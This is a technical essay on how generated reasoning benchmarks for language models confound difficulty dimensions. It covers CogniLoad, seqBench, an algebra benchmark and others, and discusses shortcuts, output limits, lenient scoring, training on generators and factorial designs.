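In every CogniLoad puzzle, the total number of statements equals the relevant ones plus the distracting ones. Someone who wants to study distraction therefore has at least two designs to choose from:

| Design | Relevant | Distracting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixed at 100, share of 5% | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total fixed at 100, share of 50% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
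| Relevant fixed at 50, share of 50% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Relevant fixed at 50, share of 5% | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If the total is fixed at 100 statements, raising the share of relevant ones from 5% to 50% replaces 45 distractors with 45 required steps. The result shows how the mixture matters in a text of a given length. If the number of relevant statements is fixed instead, lowering their share from 50% to 5% shows how much distractors hurt a solver who has the same work to do. That is closer to what people usually mean by sensitivity to distraction, but the puzzle also becomes ten times longer.

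Kaiser and colleagues fixed the total number of statements and varied the share that was relevant. Most models did worst when 25–50% of the statements were relevant, and at least somewhat better on either side of that range. GPT-5, for example, scored 97% at the lowest share, 89% in the dip and 91% at the highest share. They call the curve U-shaped and conclude that models have particular trouble with intermediate densities of distractors.

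Fixing the total number of statements can make difficulty peak at intermediate densities of relevant statements, even if there is nothing special about those densities. Suppose that relevant statements and distractors both make a puzzle harder, but that each additional one adds less than the one before. For example, let the difficulty be the square root of the number of relevant statements plus the square root of the number of distractors. With 5 relevant statements and 95 distractors, the difficulty is 2.2 + 9.7, or about 12. With 50 of each it is about 14, and with 95 relevant statements and 5 distractors it is 12 again. Adding either kind of statement alone always makes the puzzle harder, but difficulty peaks in the middle because the fixed total means that each added relevant statement replaces a distractor.

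Alternatively, models may lose track when they move between statements that apply and statements that don't. Because the order is random, a puzzle of N statements, with R relevant ones and D distractors, has on average 2RD/N switches between the two kinds. A 100-statement puzzle averages 9.5 switches at a share of 5%, 50 at 50%, and 9.5 again at 95%. This explanation fits the conclusion about intermediate densities better, but the curve alone doesn't support it over the other.

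The existing puzzles could help here, because the grid happens to contain three configurations with exactly 25 relevant statements:

- 50 statements at a share of 50%, with 25 distractors
- 100 statements at 25%, with 75 distractors
- 250 statements at 10%, with 225 distractors

Comparing these three would show how much extra distractors and extra length together reduce accuracy when the number of relevant statements stays the same. This would require no new model runs.

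A follow-up by the same researchers, *Beyond Accuracy: Decomposing the Reasoning Efficiency of LLMs* (2026), comes closer to the trade-off. (Its title resembles that of the algebra benchmark, but the two papers are unrelated.) It explains that low shares require a model to find a few relevant statements among many, while high shares require it to process many relevant changes. It also defines a workload for each puzzle, which counts all the conditions a solver must check and all the changes that apply to the queried person. If s is the share of relevant statements, the average workload is roughly

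N × (1 + s) × (d + 1) / 2

With 100 statements and d = 5, the workload rises from 315 when 5% of the statements are relevant to 450 at 50% and 585 at 95%. So the setting that is meant to control distraction also changes the workload. At 1,000 statements and 5%, the workload is 3,150, seven times the 450 of the 100-statement puzzle that also has 50 relevant statements. Because the formula multiplies all three settings, raising any one of them raises the workload unless the developer lowers another.

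### "Intrinsic difficulty" as a bundled setting

The share of relevant statements is linked to other properties by arithmetic, whereas the setting d controls several things at once because Kaiser and colleagues designed it that way. The table shows the effects at three levels of d, using averages that ignore the discarded statements.

| Property of the puzzle | d = 1 | d = 5 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
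| People | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Attributes per person | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Starting facts to read | 2 | 25 | 100 |
| Conditions and changes in an average statement | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Possible values of an attribute | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Chance that a random guess is right | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| Relevant statements that set the queried attribute | 100% | 60% | 55% |

(Some attributes have only ten values in the published list, so the chance of a lucky guess at d = 10 is nearer one in ten for those.)

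The last row shows the opposite trend from the others. A statement counts as relevant if it changes any attribute of the queried person, so a change to the person's hat counts even when the question is about socks. As d rises, a smaller share of the relevant statements directly affects the answer. The solver still has to track the other attributes, because later conditions may depend on them.

The falling chance of a lucky guess is enough to explain the results of the weakest models. Qwen3-1.7B scored 33%, 28%, 19%, 14% and 11% at the five levels of d, while random guessing would give about 33%, 25%, 17%, 13% and 9%. The model may have been close to guessing at every level, even though a chart of its scores would look as if it could handle easy puzzles but not hard ones. Guessing can't be the main explanation for GPT-5's drop from 100% to 82%, so the cause must be something else that changes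 with d.

In cognitive load theory, intrinsic load comes from the number of interacting elements, so adding people, attributes and conditions together is a reasonable way to raise it. Kaiser and colleagues also list openly what d controls. But if a model fails at d = 10, a developer can't tell whether the failure came from the number of people, the number of attributes or the length of a condition. Some of these changes would be fairly easy to separate. The generator could offer ten values for every attribute at every level, which would keep the chance of a lucky guess at one in ten. It could also vary the number of people while keeping the attributes fixed. Other changes can't be fully separated, since a condition can't mention more attributes than exist.

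### Path length in seqBench

When a property is hard to set directly, a generator can produce many items, measure the property in each, and let the user select those with the right value. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) does this with the length of a path through a maze. The model reads a list of facts about rooms, doors and keys, and has to write out the actions that bring one character to another.

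The generator first connects the rooms of a grid so that exactly one route links any two of them. It puts Alice in a random room and works backwards. It places a key in another random room, locks a door somewhere on the route between the key and Alice, and continues from the room with the key. It repeats this until it has placed the requested number of keys, and Bob starts where the process ends. Finally, it turns the maze into sentences such as "Key 5 is in room E4" and adds as many distracting facts as the noise setting requires.

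Path length is the number of actions in the correct solution. It depends on where the rooms happen to be, so the generator records it after finishing the maze instead of setting it beforehand. To study length, Ramezanali and colleagues took mazes of 40 by 40 rooms with two keys and no noise, and selected 40 problems for each length. Every model's accuracy fell steeply as the paths got longer.

Selecting mazes by solution length keeps the maze size and the number of keys fixed, but other properties can change with the length. In mazes with short solutions, Bob, the keys and Alice happen to be close together. Longer solutions probably pass more side passages that the model has to rule out, and revisit more rooms. The answer also unavoidably gets longer, because the model has to write down every action.

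Increasing path length also changes either the share of listed facts that are relevant or the length of the text. A maze of 1,600 rooms with one route between any two has 1,599 connections. If the item lists all of them, a route through 20 doors uses about 1% of the connections and a route through 200 doors uses about 13%. If the item lists only the connections on the route, the share stays at 100%, but the text for the longer route is about ten times as long. The paper's description of noise-free items fits either design.

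The experiment on keys is also constrained by an identity. Ramezanali and colleagues varied the number of keys while selecting solutions of 40 to 60 actions. Each key takes three actions, because Bob has to pick it up, use it and unlock the door. A 50-action solution with five keys therefore has 15 fewer walking steps than one without keys. The comparison replaces walking with handling keys, as CogniLoad replaces distractors with required steps. Length could also explain part of the apparent effect of keys if items with more keys tend to be near the upper end of the range, since the decay curve fitted for Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from about 63% accuracy at 40 actions to 50% at 60.

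Ramezanali and colleagues call the number of keys the "backtracking count", but a key doesn't guarantee backtracking. In both worked examples with keys that they show to the models, the key lies on the way and Bob never enters a room twice. A user who cares about backtracking could instead count the revisited rooms in each solution and select mazes by that number, as long as the generator stores the full maze. The same method could match short and long paths on side passages.

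### Structural overlap in the algebra benchmark

Patil and colleagues claim that each generator changes one parameter and keeps the other eight dimensions at their minimum, which is stronger than the claims made for either of these benchmarks. Their claim can't be literally true under their own definitions.

Length (D1) is the simplest example of a dimension that cannot always be held fixed. An expression made of additions, subtractions and multiplications has one more number than it has operators, so n operations give 2n + 1 tokens. Raising tree depth (D2), working memory (D4), counting load (D7) or chain length (D8) means adding operations, which also increases length. The minimum level of D1 is 5 tokens, but the longest D4 items, with 200 products, have 799, more than the longest D1 items.

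D2, the depth of the tree, and D8, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, overlap even more closely. For expressions like these, the two are always equal, because each operator on the deepest path needs the result of the operator below it. A generator therefore can't raise D2 to 6 and leave D8 at 1.

Patil and colleagues separate the two dimensions by how much a solver must remember. A D8 chain has a single running result, but they write that at depth d of D2 a model must hold 2^d partial results at once, or 32 at depth 5 and 64 at depth 6. They use this doubling to explain why accuracy drops so steeply. But 2^d is how many numbers are at the bottom of a full tree, where both sides of every operator branch again at each level above the bottom. Even in a full tree, a solver who finishes one side before starting the other needs to hold only about one result per level.

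Instead of full trees, the D2 generator builds one-sided trees, in which each operator combines a single number with the rest of the expression. The example 3+7×(6+5×(2+5×(3+3×4))) can be solved from the inside out: 12, 15, 75, 77, 385, 391, 2,737 and 2,740. Each step has one running result, as in D8. The demand on memory doesn't double from one level to the next, so it can't explain the steep drop.

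D4 has a similar problem. Patil and colleagues define it as the number of results that must coexist before any of them can be combined. In 3×2+6×5+8×4, however, a solver can compute 6, then add 30 to get 36, then add 32 to get 68. The solver only has to keep track of a running total and the current product, whether there are three products or 200. A model may work out all the products first, but the item doesn't require it. And since the prompt asks for step-by-step solutions, the model can write the products down.

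D1, D4 and D7 are all flat sums, but their levels look very different because D1 is measured in tokens, D4 in products and D7 in terms. Converting the published failure points to operation counts puts all five dimensions on one scale.

| Dimension | Operations in an item | Results reported | The same in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, length | (tokens − 1) / 2 | Scores spread from 75 tokens; GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku at 0% by 201 | 37; 100 |
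| D4, K products | 2K − 1 | All seven models at 100% with 12 products and at 0% with 30 | 23; 59 |
| D7, K identical terms | K − 1 | Llama 3 8B fails from 25 terms; three models at 0% from 60 | 24; 59 |
| D2, depth | Equal to the depth | All models at 100% at depth 4; only Qwen3 235B above 0% at depth 7 | 4; 7 |
| D8, chain length | Equal to the steps | Most models at 100% at 4 steps; most have failed by 7 | 4; 7 |

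(The D2 counts may be too low. The example above, which Patil and colleagues give as depth 6, contains eight nested operations.)

On this scale, the five dimensions look more like two groups. Models fail on flat sums after some tens of operations, and on nested expressions after about five to seven. Patil and colleagues present the collapse on D4 as their main finding, but it falls within the range where models also fail on long sums without products. That weakens the argument that the collapse reveals a limit on how many results a model can hold.

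Qwen3 235B scored 0% on sums of 30 products, which have 119 tokens, but above 40% on plain sums of 201 tokens, so D4 does not seem to be only a measure of length. Something about the products made those items harder for the model. It could equally be the need to remember the products, the multiplications themselves, or the larger numbers to add.

D2 and D8 don't behave identically either. GPT-4o Mini solved some D2 items at depth 6, but no D8 items with five or more steps. Both have a single running result and the same number of dependent steps, so the difference must come from properties that neither dimension is supposed to measure. D8 includes subtraction, which D2 doesn't. A solver also works through a D8 chain from left to right, but through a D2 item from the innermost bracket out.

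The size of the numbers may also contribute, because the limits on D8's running values let later steps of a chain involve much larger numbers than the first. If the generator uses its three operators equally often, a chain of 12 steps contains four multiplications on average. Four multiplications by 5 turn a starting value of 5 into 3,125. So the limits don't keep D9, numeric magnitude, at its minimum of one digit.

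### Matched controls and padding

Overlap between dimensions can also be useful, because two sets of items that share most of their structure can serve as controls for each other. The algebra benchmark contains a better control for counting than the exponentiation items Patil and colleagues used, which are much shorter than the D7 sums. A sum of 100 identical terms has 199 tokens and 99 additions, while an exponentiation needs only a few of either. A model that solves the exponentiation but misses the sum may have trouble with counting or with any long sum.

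A D1 item of about the same length rules out that second explanation, because it is also a flat sum of one-digit numbers and the main difference is that its terms aren't all the same. At around 100 terms, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0% on D1 and 100% on D7. This supports the suggestion that it multiplied, since it couldn't add that many numbers one by one. Llama 3 8B shows the opposite pattern at around 25 terms. It failed on identical terms, while all models reportedly stayed above 67% on different terms. That would be good evidence of a specific problem with counting, but the same passage reports that Gemma 3 12B failed completely at this length, so the 67% figure needs checking against the raw scores.

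A benchmark can also control for other differences by generating matched pairs. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if the number of counters in a Petri net can grow without limit. The nets come in pairs, one where it can and one where it can't, with similar numbers of places, connections and starting counters, so a model can't do well by answering yes for big nets and no for small ones. For questions about whether a system can get stuck, the two nets in a pair differ only in the order in which their parts claim shared resources.

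When an identity forces the length to change along with another dimension, *padding* can keep the length fixed. Suppose a developer wants to compare two CogniLoad puzzles that each have 25 relevant statements, one with 25 distractors and the other with 75. The second puzzle is 50 statements longer. If the developer adds 50 neutral sentences to the first, perhaps about the weather, both puzzles have 100 statements. Padding is now a third term in the identity, and the puzzles differ only in whether those 50 statements are padding or distractors. The padding is meant to be an incidental, but it could have an effect of its own, so the developer should test for one, for example by comparing padded and unpadded versions of the same puzzle.

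### Separate settings and measured properties

A generator can also have separate settings for the structure that determines the answer and for the distractors. Koussios and colleagues do this for five of their six tasks. One setting controls how many times the generator expands the part of the net that determines the answer, and the other controls how much irrelevant structure it adds around that part. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a grid of the two settings, with 50 items in each cell.

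The benchmark defines its second setting, the number of distracting additions, as a multiple of the first, the size of the core. If the multiple is 0.4, a core of 10 elements gets 4 additions and a core of 20 gets 8. To enlarge the core from 10 to 20 and keep 4 additions, a developer has to lower the multiple to 0.2. The published Easy, Medium and Hard levels raise both settings together, so a drop in performance from Easy to Hard is hard to attribute to either one.

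The sixth task doesn't allow a separation. The model has to count how many different states a net can reach within three moves. Any working part added to the net can change that number, so no working part is irrelevant. Koussios and colleagues therefore leave out the distractor setting.

Whatever the settings are, the developer can measure the finished items and publish the results. Koussios and colleagues report the average size of their nets at each level. In the task on unlimited growth, the average number of connections rises from 217 at Easy to 400 at Medium and 632 at Hard. CogniLoad's workload formula and seqBench's recorded path lengths give a value for each item, so other researchers can check whether a supposedly fixed property stayed fixed, and can regroup the items if it didn't.

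*X-RAY* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) translates mathematics and science problems into formal code and computes four properties of each: the number of conditions that must hold at once, the depth of nesting, the degree to which conditions share variables, and the length of the shortest chain of steps to the answer. It then modifies the problems with operations that are supposed to change one property and leave the other three stable.

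One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows why even four measurements may not be enough. The original problem asks how many numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7. There are 28. To make the problem harder, they first require the sum of the digits to be prime, and then also require that the digits never decrease from left to right. But a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, and the only prime divisible by 3 is 3 itself. The first added condition therefore leaves only the number 3, and the second removes nothing. A solver who notices the connection has an easier problem than before, even though it has more conditions. Gao and colleagues also vary the divisor and the upper limit, so only some of their items have this flaw, and recording the number of solutions would identify them.

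A benchmark can't measure the separate effects of two properties that always occur together. Gao and colleagues sorted a large collection of school mathematics problems by depth of reasoning and complexity of expression, and few or no problems were both very deep and very complex. A developer has to generate such missing combinations deliberately, but some are logically impossible. For example, no generator can produce an expression that is deep but has no long chain of steps.

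## Faults in items and scoring that look like difficulty

A developer can isolate a dimension well and still get a misleading accuracy curve. Accuracy may fall from one level to the next because clues to the answer become rarer, because the model reaches its output limit, or because the scoring program makes mistakes. It may also stay high because the model was trained on items from the same generator. Each fault has a check, though some checks catch only crude cases.

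### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature of an item that lets a model get the answer without doing the intended work. If a generator makes items with the answer "yes" slightly longer than items with the answer "no", a model can do well by judging length. Established test sets have such flaws too. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rule that ignores the content gets 73% right on one public test where guessing would get 50%.

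Their own benchmark has 13 generators for decisions that AI systems make, such as whether to approve a request. Most items come in groups, usually pairs, whose members differ in one decisive detail. In one pair, the price of an article plus shipping must stay below 500.84 kronor. Shipping is 24.03 kronor in one item and 24.05 in the other, so the totals are 500.83 and 500.85. A rule based on length would normally treat both items alike and get exactly one right, so it would get no credit if scoring required solving both.

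Zhuang and colleagues also audited the generators:

- They trained simple classifiers to predict the answer from the words in an item, ignoring word order. One saw only the answer options, one saw the question and the options, and one saw the description of the case.
- For yes/no questions, they looked for the single cut-off in characters, or in lines, that best separated the two answers.
- They counted how often the right answer stood in each position.
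- For each generator, a colleague who had not read its code wrote a second program to solve the items. It agreed with all 600 answers every time.

The classifiers and cut-offs did little better than guessing. On a task with five options, for example, the classifier that saw only the options got 21.3% right, compared with 20% for guessing.

But these probes can miss shortcuts that use part of the content. In one task, the solver must judge whether an AI agent's call to a software tool is valid. The word classifiers and length cut-offs scored only 50–53% on it, but Zhuang and colleagues found that a solver can get 91.7% right by checking the call against the tool's schema (the formal description of what the tool accepts) and ignoring the rest of the case.

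A shortcut harms a diagnosis most when it works better at some levels than at others. In the first version of a task about room bookings, a simple check of opening hours, seats and equipment caught 60% of the impossible bookings at levels 2 and 3. The revised generator reduced this to 30% at level 2 and 15% at level 3. A model that did only this check and confirmed every booking that passed would never reject a valid booking, so it would solve 30% of the pairs at level 2 and 15% at level 3. Its score would halve even though it did the same check at both levels. A developer should therefore run every probe separately at each level and compare the probe's curve with the model's.

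The order in which a generator builds an item can also leave clues. Koussios and colleagues shuffle the identifiers in a PetriBench net before writing it out. If they numbered the parts in order of construction, low numbers would mark the important ones, and a model could skip the distractors without understanding the net.

They also tested whether simple totals, such as the number of places, connections and starting counters, predict the answer. For each type of question, they fitted a linear model to these totals and tested it on items it had not seen. The model's accuracy ranged from 4.8 percentage points below a trivial baseline to 4.0 points above it. Useful information wouldn't make predictions worse, so the negative results suggest how much these differences vary by chance, and a gain of 4.0 points is weak evidence of a shortcut. The test can't rule out subtler shortcuts, because the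 totals don't capture how the parts connect.

### Output limits

Models that reason in writing can run out of tokens before they answer. In CogniLoad, Kaiser and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens for the puzzle and response together and counted any response that reached the limit as wrong. They also published the number of such cases, which shows how much the limit mattered for two of the models. Each row covers 350 puzzles.

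| Statements in the puzzle | Gemini 2.5 Pro: right | Reached the limit | Other errors | GPT-5 nano: right | Reached the limit | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 348 | 0 | 2 | 264 | 0 | 86 |
| 50 | 344 | 1 | 5 | 167 | 0 | 183 |
| 100 | 287 | 48 | 15 | 130 | 0 | 220 |
| 250 | 72 | 268 | 10 | 86 | 0 | 264 |

At 250 statements the two models have similar scores, 21% and 25%, for different reasons. GPT-5 nano finished every puzzle but got most of them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely gave a wrong answer, but it usually didn't reach any answer. Its score on length therefore partly measures how much it writes.

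With unlimited space, Gemini 2.5 Pro could have scored anywhere from 21% to 97% at this length, depending on how many of the 268 unfinished puzzles it would have solved. It got 72 of the 82 finished puzzles right (88%), but we can't assume the same rate for the others, because at least 60 of those 82 had the lowest intrinsic difficulty, d = 1. The benchmark has 70 such puzzles at this length, and the model reached the limit on only 10 puzzles with d = 1 across all lengths.

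The limit also affects the other dimensions. At d = 10, it accounts for 88 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 failures, so the model's apparent sensitivity to intrinsic difficulty is also mostly due to the limit. Kaiser and colleagues summarize each model's tolerance for length as the number of statements at which they predict 50% accuracy. This number is 153 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 357 for OpenAI's o3, but a larger limit might change that comparison considerably.

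A fixed limit is reasonable if the developer wants to know what a model can do within it, and Kaiser and colleagues describe the overflows as a sign of inefficient reasoning. But a developer who wants to learn about reasoning over long texts should rerun the unfinished items with more space. At the least, the developer should report them separately, as Koussios and colleagues do for PetriBench, where they also distinguish them from finished responses in which their program could find no answer.

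*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study by Apple researchers, tested models on generated puzzles of increasing size. One was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models failed beyond about eight disks, and critics argued that output limits left them no room to write the solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates about 10 tokens per move, so writing out the solution once takes about 2,600 tokens for 8 disks, 10,000 for 10 and 330,000 for 15. The output limit is a plausible explanation for failure at 15 disks but a poor one at 8, unless the model repeats the list of moves many times as it works.

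In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. They conclude that output limits explain only part of the original result.

### Scoring and answer keys

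In the algebra benchmark, Patil and colleagues accept an answer within 0.5% of the true value. One item in the counting dimension, D7, might be the sum of 300 sevens, which is 2,100. The margin is 10.5, so a model that counts only 299 sevens still passes with 2,093. For K copies of a number v, the margin is 0.005 × Kv, which is at least v whenever K is 200 or more. So at 200 and 300 terms, the two hardest levels, a model no longer has to count exactly, as it does at 150.

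This probably didn't create the most striking D7 result, because Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% at every level, including those where only an exact count would pass. But the problem gets worse as the benchmark grows. At 1,000 terms, a count that is wrong by five would pass.

The tolerance affects other dimensions too. The longest items in D1 are sums of 376 one-digit numbers. If the digits 1 to 9 are equally common, the total is about 1,880 and the tolerance about 9.4, so a model can leave out any one number and still pass. Qwen3 235B's 20% score at this level may include answers with this error.

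In D9, the multiplication dimension, a good estimate is enough to pass. The published 15-digit item is 492950566229566 × 177454928531585. Rounding each factor to three digits gives 493 × 177 = 87,261. With the right number of zeros added, this answer is about 0.25% too low and still passes. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% on eight-digit factors, but this doesn't show that they multiplied exactly.

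The fix is to require exact answers when the true answer is a whole number and to keep the tolerance for functions such as logarithms. If Patil and colleagues saved the responses, they could rescore them without running the models again.

The scoring program can also contain plain mistakes. To find faults in their own suite of generators, Lacombe and colleagues later had language models review the code and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the easiest items, because failure on an easy item often means the item is faulty. Other models and then people reviewed each suspicious case. The researchers applied the same audit to two other public collections and confirmed serious faults in 13 of the 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym and in nine SynLogic generators. One scoring program gave full marks to any answer that wasn't empty, and one generator printed clues that could contradict its stored solution.

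An item may also have no solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* used a river-crossing puzzle in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The paper increased the number of pairs but kept three seats in the boat. With three seats, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, so every model was bound to fail those items. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for as many as 100 pairs when the boat had four seats.

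The Apple researchers later limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. In a reply added to *The Illusion of Thinking*, they argue that their main finding stands because most models already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. This fairly defends the claim that models failed early, but the scores above five pairs contain no information about the models. A developer can prevent this problem by having a solver confirm every item before any model sees it, as Patil and colleagues do with SymPy.

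### Training on the generator

Generated benchmarks protect against memorised answers because the developer can replace the items with new ones. Koussios and colleagues warn that their generators could end up as training material, so they recommend testing on newly generated items. But new items don't help if the model has trained on other items from the same generator. A model trained on thousands of CogniLoad puzzles has learned the sentence patterns, the order of events and perhaps an efficient way to keep notes, all of which carry over to new puzzles.

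The point at which a model fails may reflect the range it was trained on. If a model was trained on chains of up to eight steps and fails at nine, the developer might mistake this for a limit of its memory or architecture. A model trained on only one dimension would also appear to have a special strength in it.

Developers now often publish generators for training as well as testing. *REASONING GYM* (2025) presents its generators as environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets a reward for right answers. *ArgGYM* (2026) describes a fixed test of 1,440 items on structured argument, and its generators can supply more items whose automatic scores serve as rewards. *ReSyn* (2026) lists several projects that trained models on generated problems. Kaiser and colleagues suggest using CogniLoad for training too, and Patil and colleagues plan to test whether training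 on problems from their generator improves a model's algebra.

This practice can raise scores greatly, as it did for the small model that Yang and colleagues trained on GRADS questions. Some of the improvement may reflect real ability. *ReSyn* cites work in which training on a few generated tasks also improved results in competition mathematics. When Lacombe and colleagues added their generated problems to the training of a three-billion-parameter model, its score rose from 33 to 42 on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, but by only about one point or less on two other reasoning tests. Gains on unrelated tests show that a model can learn more than a generator's format, but they don't show how much of its improvement on the generator's own items comes from the format.

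To check whether a model has the underlying ability, a developer could write a second, private generator that varies the same dimension in a different form, for example by turning seqBench's room-and-key mazes into railway journeys. A model with that ability should fail at similar levels on both. A sudden drop in performance just beyond the highest published level would be another warning sign.

New items from the same generator can't replace this test. Zhuang and colleagues generated 4,200 new items and found that the ranking of 34 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994. This shows that their results don't depend on the particular items, but a model trained on the generator would do equally well on both sets.

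If the algebra benchmark's generator first became public with the paper in April 2026, training on its output can't explain the published results, because all seven models are older. Those models may have trained on similar sums from elsewhere, and later models could have trained on the generator's output.

### Results in the algebra benchmark that need a rerun

Some of the published curves have shapes that are hard to explain by growing difficulty alone. On D8, GPT-4o Mini solved every chain of four steps and no chain of five. Patil and colleagues explain failures on this dimension by errors that accumulate from step to step. If a model makes an error at each step with the same probability e, and any error spoils the answer, it solves a chain of n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ:

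| Error rate per step | 4 steps | 5 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 95% | 89% |
| 5% | 81% | 77% | 54% |
| 20% | 41% | 33% | 7% |
| 50% | 6% | 3% | 0.02% |

A constant error rate per step can't make accuracy fall from 100% to 0% when one step is added. Patil and colleagues use a 5% rate as an example and write that the chance of an error exceeds 50% by step 12. The correct figure is 46%, and all seven models scored zero at that length. Something must have changed between four and five steps, such as the size of the numbers, the way the model wrote its solution or the way the program read the answer. The published results don't show which.

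Accuracy on D4 collapses similarly, from 100% at 23 operations to 0% at 59 for all seven models. Even a model that solved only 95% of the shorter sums should still solve about 88% of the longer ones if its error rate per operation stayed constant. The zeros are more surprising because the tolerance widens as the sums grow. With 200 products, the total is about 5,000 and the margin about 25, so a model could leave out an average product and still pass.

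Qwen3 235B's zeros stand out even allowing for the extra work of the products, because in D1 it stayed above 40% as the sums grew towards 501 tokens, which is 251 one-digit numbers. (The appendix leaves unclear whether its drop to 20% came at that level or at the next.)

A fault in the items, instructions or scoring program could also explain the shared threshold on D4, since all seven models had these in common as well as their architecture. So could an output limit, since Patil and colleagues don't report one. At 10 tokens per operation, a written solution takes about 230 tokens for 12 products and 590 for 30, so a limit of 500 would allow the first and cut off the second. But the same limit should also have stopped Qwen3 235B on most of the long sums in D1, unless it added the digits without writing out the steps, so this explanation doesn't fit easily either.

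GPT-4o Mini's isolated success on D7, at 100 identical terms, may be due entirely to how easy it is to multiply by 100. But if the repeated number always has one digit, as in the published examples, each level has at most nine different items, and a few lucky or unlucky ones can change the score a lot. The number of items is also in doubt, since scores such as 17% and 67% are impossible with 50 items per level.

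A rerun should use new random seeds, test every number of products between 12 and 30, and save the full responses. The developer could then sort the failures into unfinished responses, answers that the program couldn't read, and wrong calculations. For the wrong calculations, the first incorrect step would show whether the model left out a product or made a mistake in multiplication or addition.

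## Testing dimensions in combination, and how interactions are measured

Separate accuracy curves for each dimension don't show how a model will do on items that are hard in two ways at once. A long expression with big numbers may lower accuracy by about the sum of the drops that length and number size cause separately, or by far more.

### What a one-at-a-time design leaves out

In the earlier example with sums of products, a model scored 95% at the baseline, 90% with more products, 90% with longer factors, and 30% with both instead of the 85% that adding the losses would predict. A one-at-a-time design contains only the first three of these configurations, so it can't distinguish this model from one that really does score 85%. Measuring the interaction takes all four scores:

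interaction = (both raised − only digits raised) − (only products raised − baseline)

Here the interaction is (30 − 90) − (90 − 95) = −55 points. The extra products lower the score by 5 points when the factors are short and by 60 when they are long.

In their algebra benchmark, Patil and colleagues raise one dimension at a time and keep the other eight at their minimum. Some dimensions still rise together because of how they are defined, but no set of items raises two dimensions separately and then together. Adding more items per level therefore wouldn't make it possible to measure interactions.

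Saltelli and Annoni made a geometric argument against such designs in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the output of a mathematical model depends on its inputs, and one-at-a-time designs are popular there too. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain the argument with a cube whose sides have length 1. Each point in the cube is a combination of three inputs, and the baseline is at the centre. Moving one input to its minimum or maximum leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner. All the tested points therefore lie inside the ball that just touches the six faces. That ball fills about half of the cube, but with more inputs its share shrinks quickly:

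| Inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 9 | 0.64% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

For nine inputs, the ball's volume is (32π⁴/945) / 2⁹, or 0.0064, which is 0.64% of the cube. In the algebra benchmark, the baseline is a corner of the cube, since every dimension starts at its minimum. Each dimension can rise by a whole side, so the ball has a radius of 1 instead of ½, but only 1/512 of it lies inside the cube, so the share is the same. The 0.64% overstates the design's coverage, because the design tests points only along nine edges.

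These percentages measure how much a design leaves untested, not whether anything surprising happens there. If the effects add up on a known scale, the nine curves can predict every combination. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) gives Saltelli's example of the opposite case, a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of inputs. A one-at-a-time design can't show which case applies.

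Varying one dimension at a time makes the results easy to interpret. As Saltelli and colleagues note, if only one input changed, it must have caused the change in the output. Patil and colleagues give the same reason for their design, and it is a good one for explaining a failure near the baseline. But their baseline consists of the easiest items the generator can produce, so each curve shows how a dimension affects an otherwise trivial problem.

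### An interaction the algebra benchmark can't estimate

Patil and colleagues nevertheless report an interaction. They write that large numbers are manageable in addition but not in multiplication, and for this reason they treat D9, numeric magnitude, as part of an interaction with D3, the operator. Estimating it would require four groups of items, and they have three:

| | One-digit numbers | Fifteen-digit numbers |
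|---|---|---|
| Addition | About 100% | No items |
| Multiplication | About 100% | 0% |

All the D9 items are multiplications. According to the appendix, every model handles large numbers well in addition, but the benchmark includes no additions of two large numbers. The claim is probably right, since multiplying two fifteen-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 products of single digits, while adding them takes 15 column sums. But this argument rests on arithmetic and earlier studies, and a set of fifteen-digit additions could easily test the claim directly.

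They claim more broadly that the effect of operators is "context-gated", meaning that a hard operator causes catastrophic failure only when other dimensions are also high. This would explain why the models scored close to 100% on nearly every operator, but they would also score that well if these operators were easy for them in every context. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no items that combine hard operators with, say, deep nesting.

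### Factorial designs and their costs

A factorial design tests the combinations directly. With two levels for each dimension, low and high, nine dimensions give 2⁹ = 512 configurations. Using all 89 levels of the algebra benchmark would give about 690 million. Several cheaper designs lie between 512 and the ten configurations of a two-level one-at-a-time design:

| Design for nine dimensions | Configurations | What it can estimate |
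|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10 | Each effect at the baseline, and no interactions |
| Baseline, every single dimension, every pair | 46 | Each effect and all 36 pair interactions, at the baseline only |
| One at a time from ten different baselines | Up to 100 | Whether an effect changes from place to place, but not which dimension changes it |
| Thirty-second fraction | 16 | Average effects, each of them mixed with at least one pair interaction |
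| Sixteenth fraction | 32 | Average effects separate from pair interactions, which are mixed with each other |
| Quarter fraction | 128 | Average effects and all pair interactions, if interactions of four or more dimensions are negligible |
| Full two-level design | 512 | All effects and interactions at these two levels |

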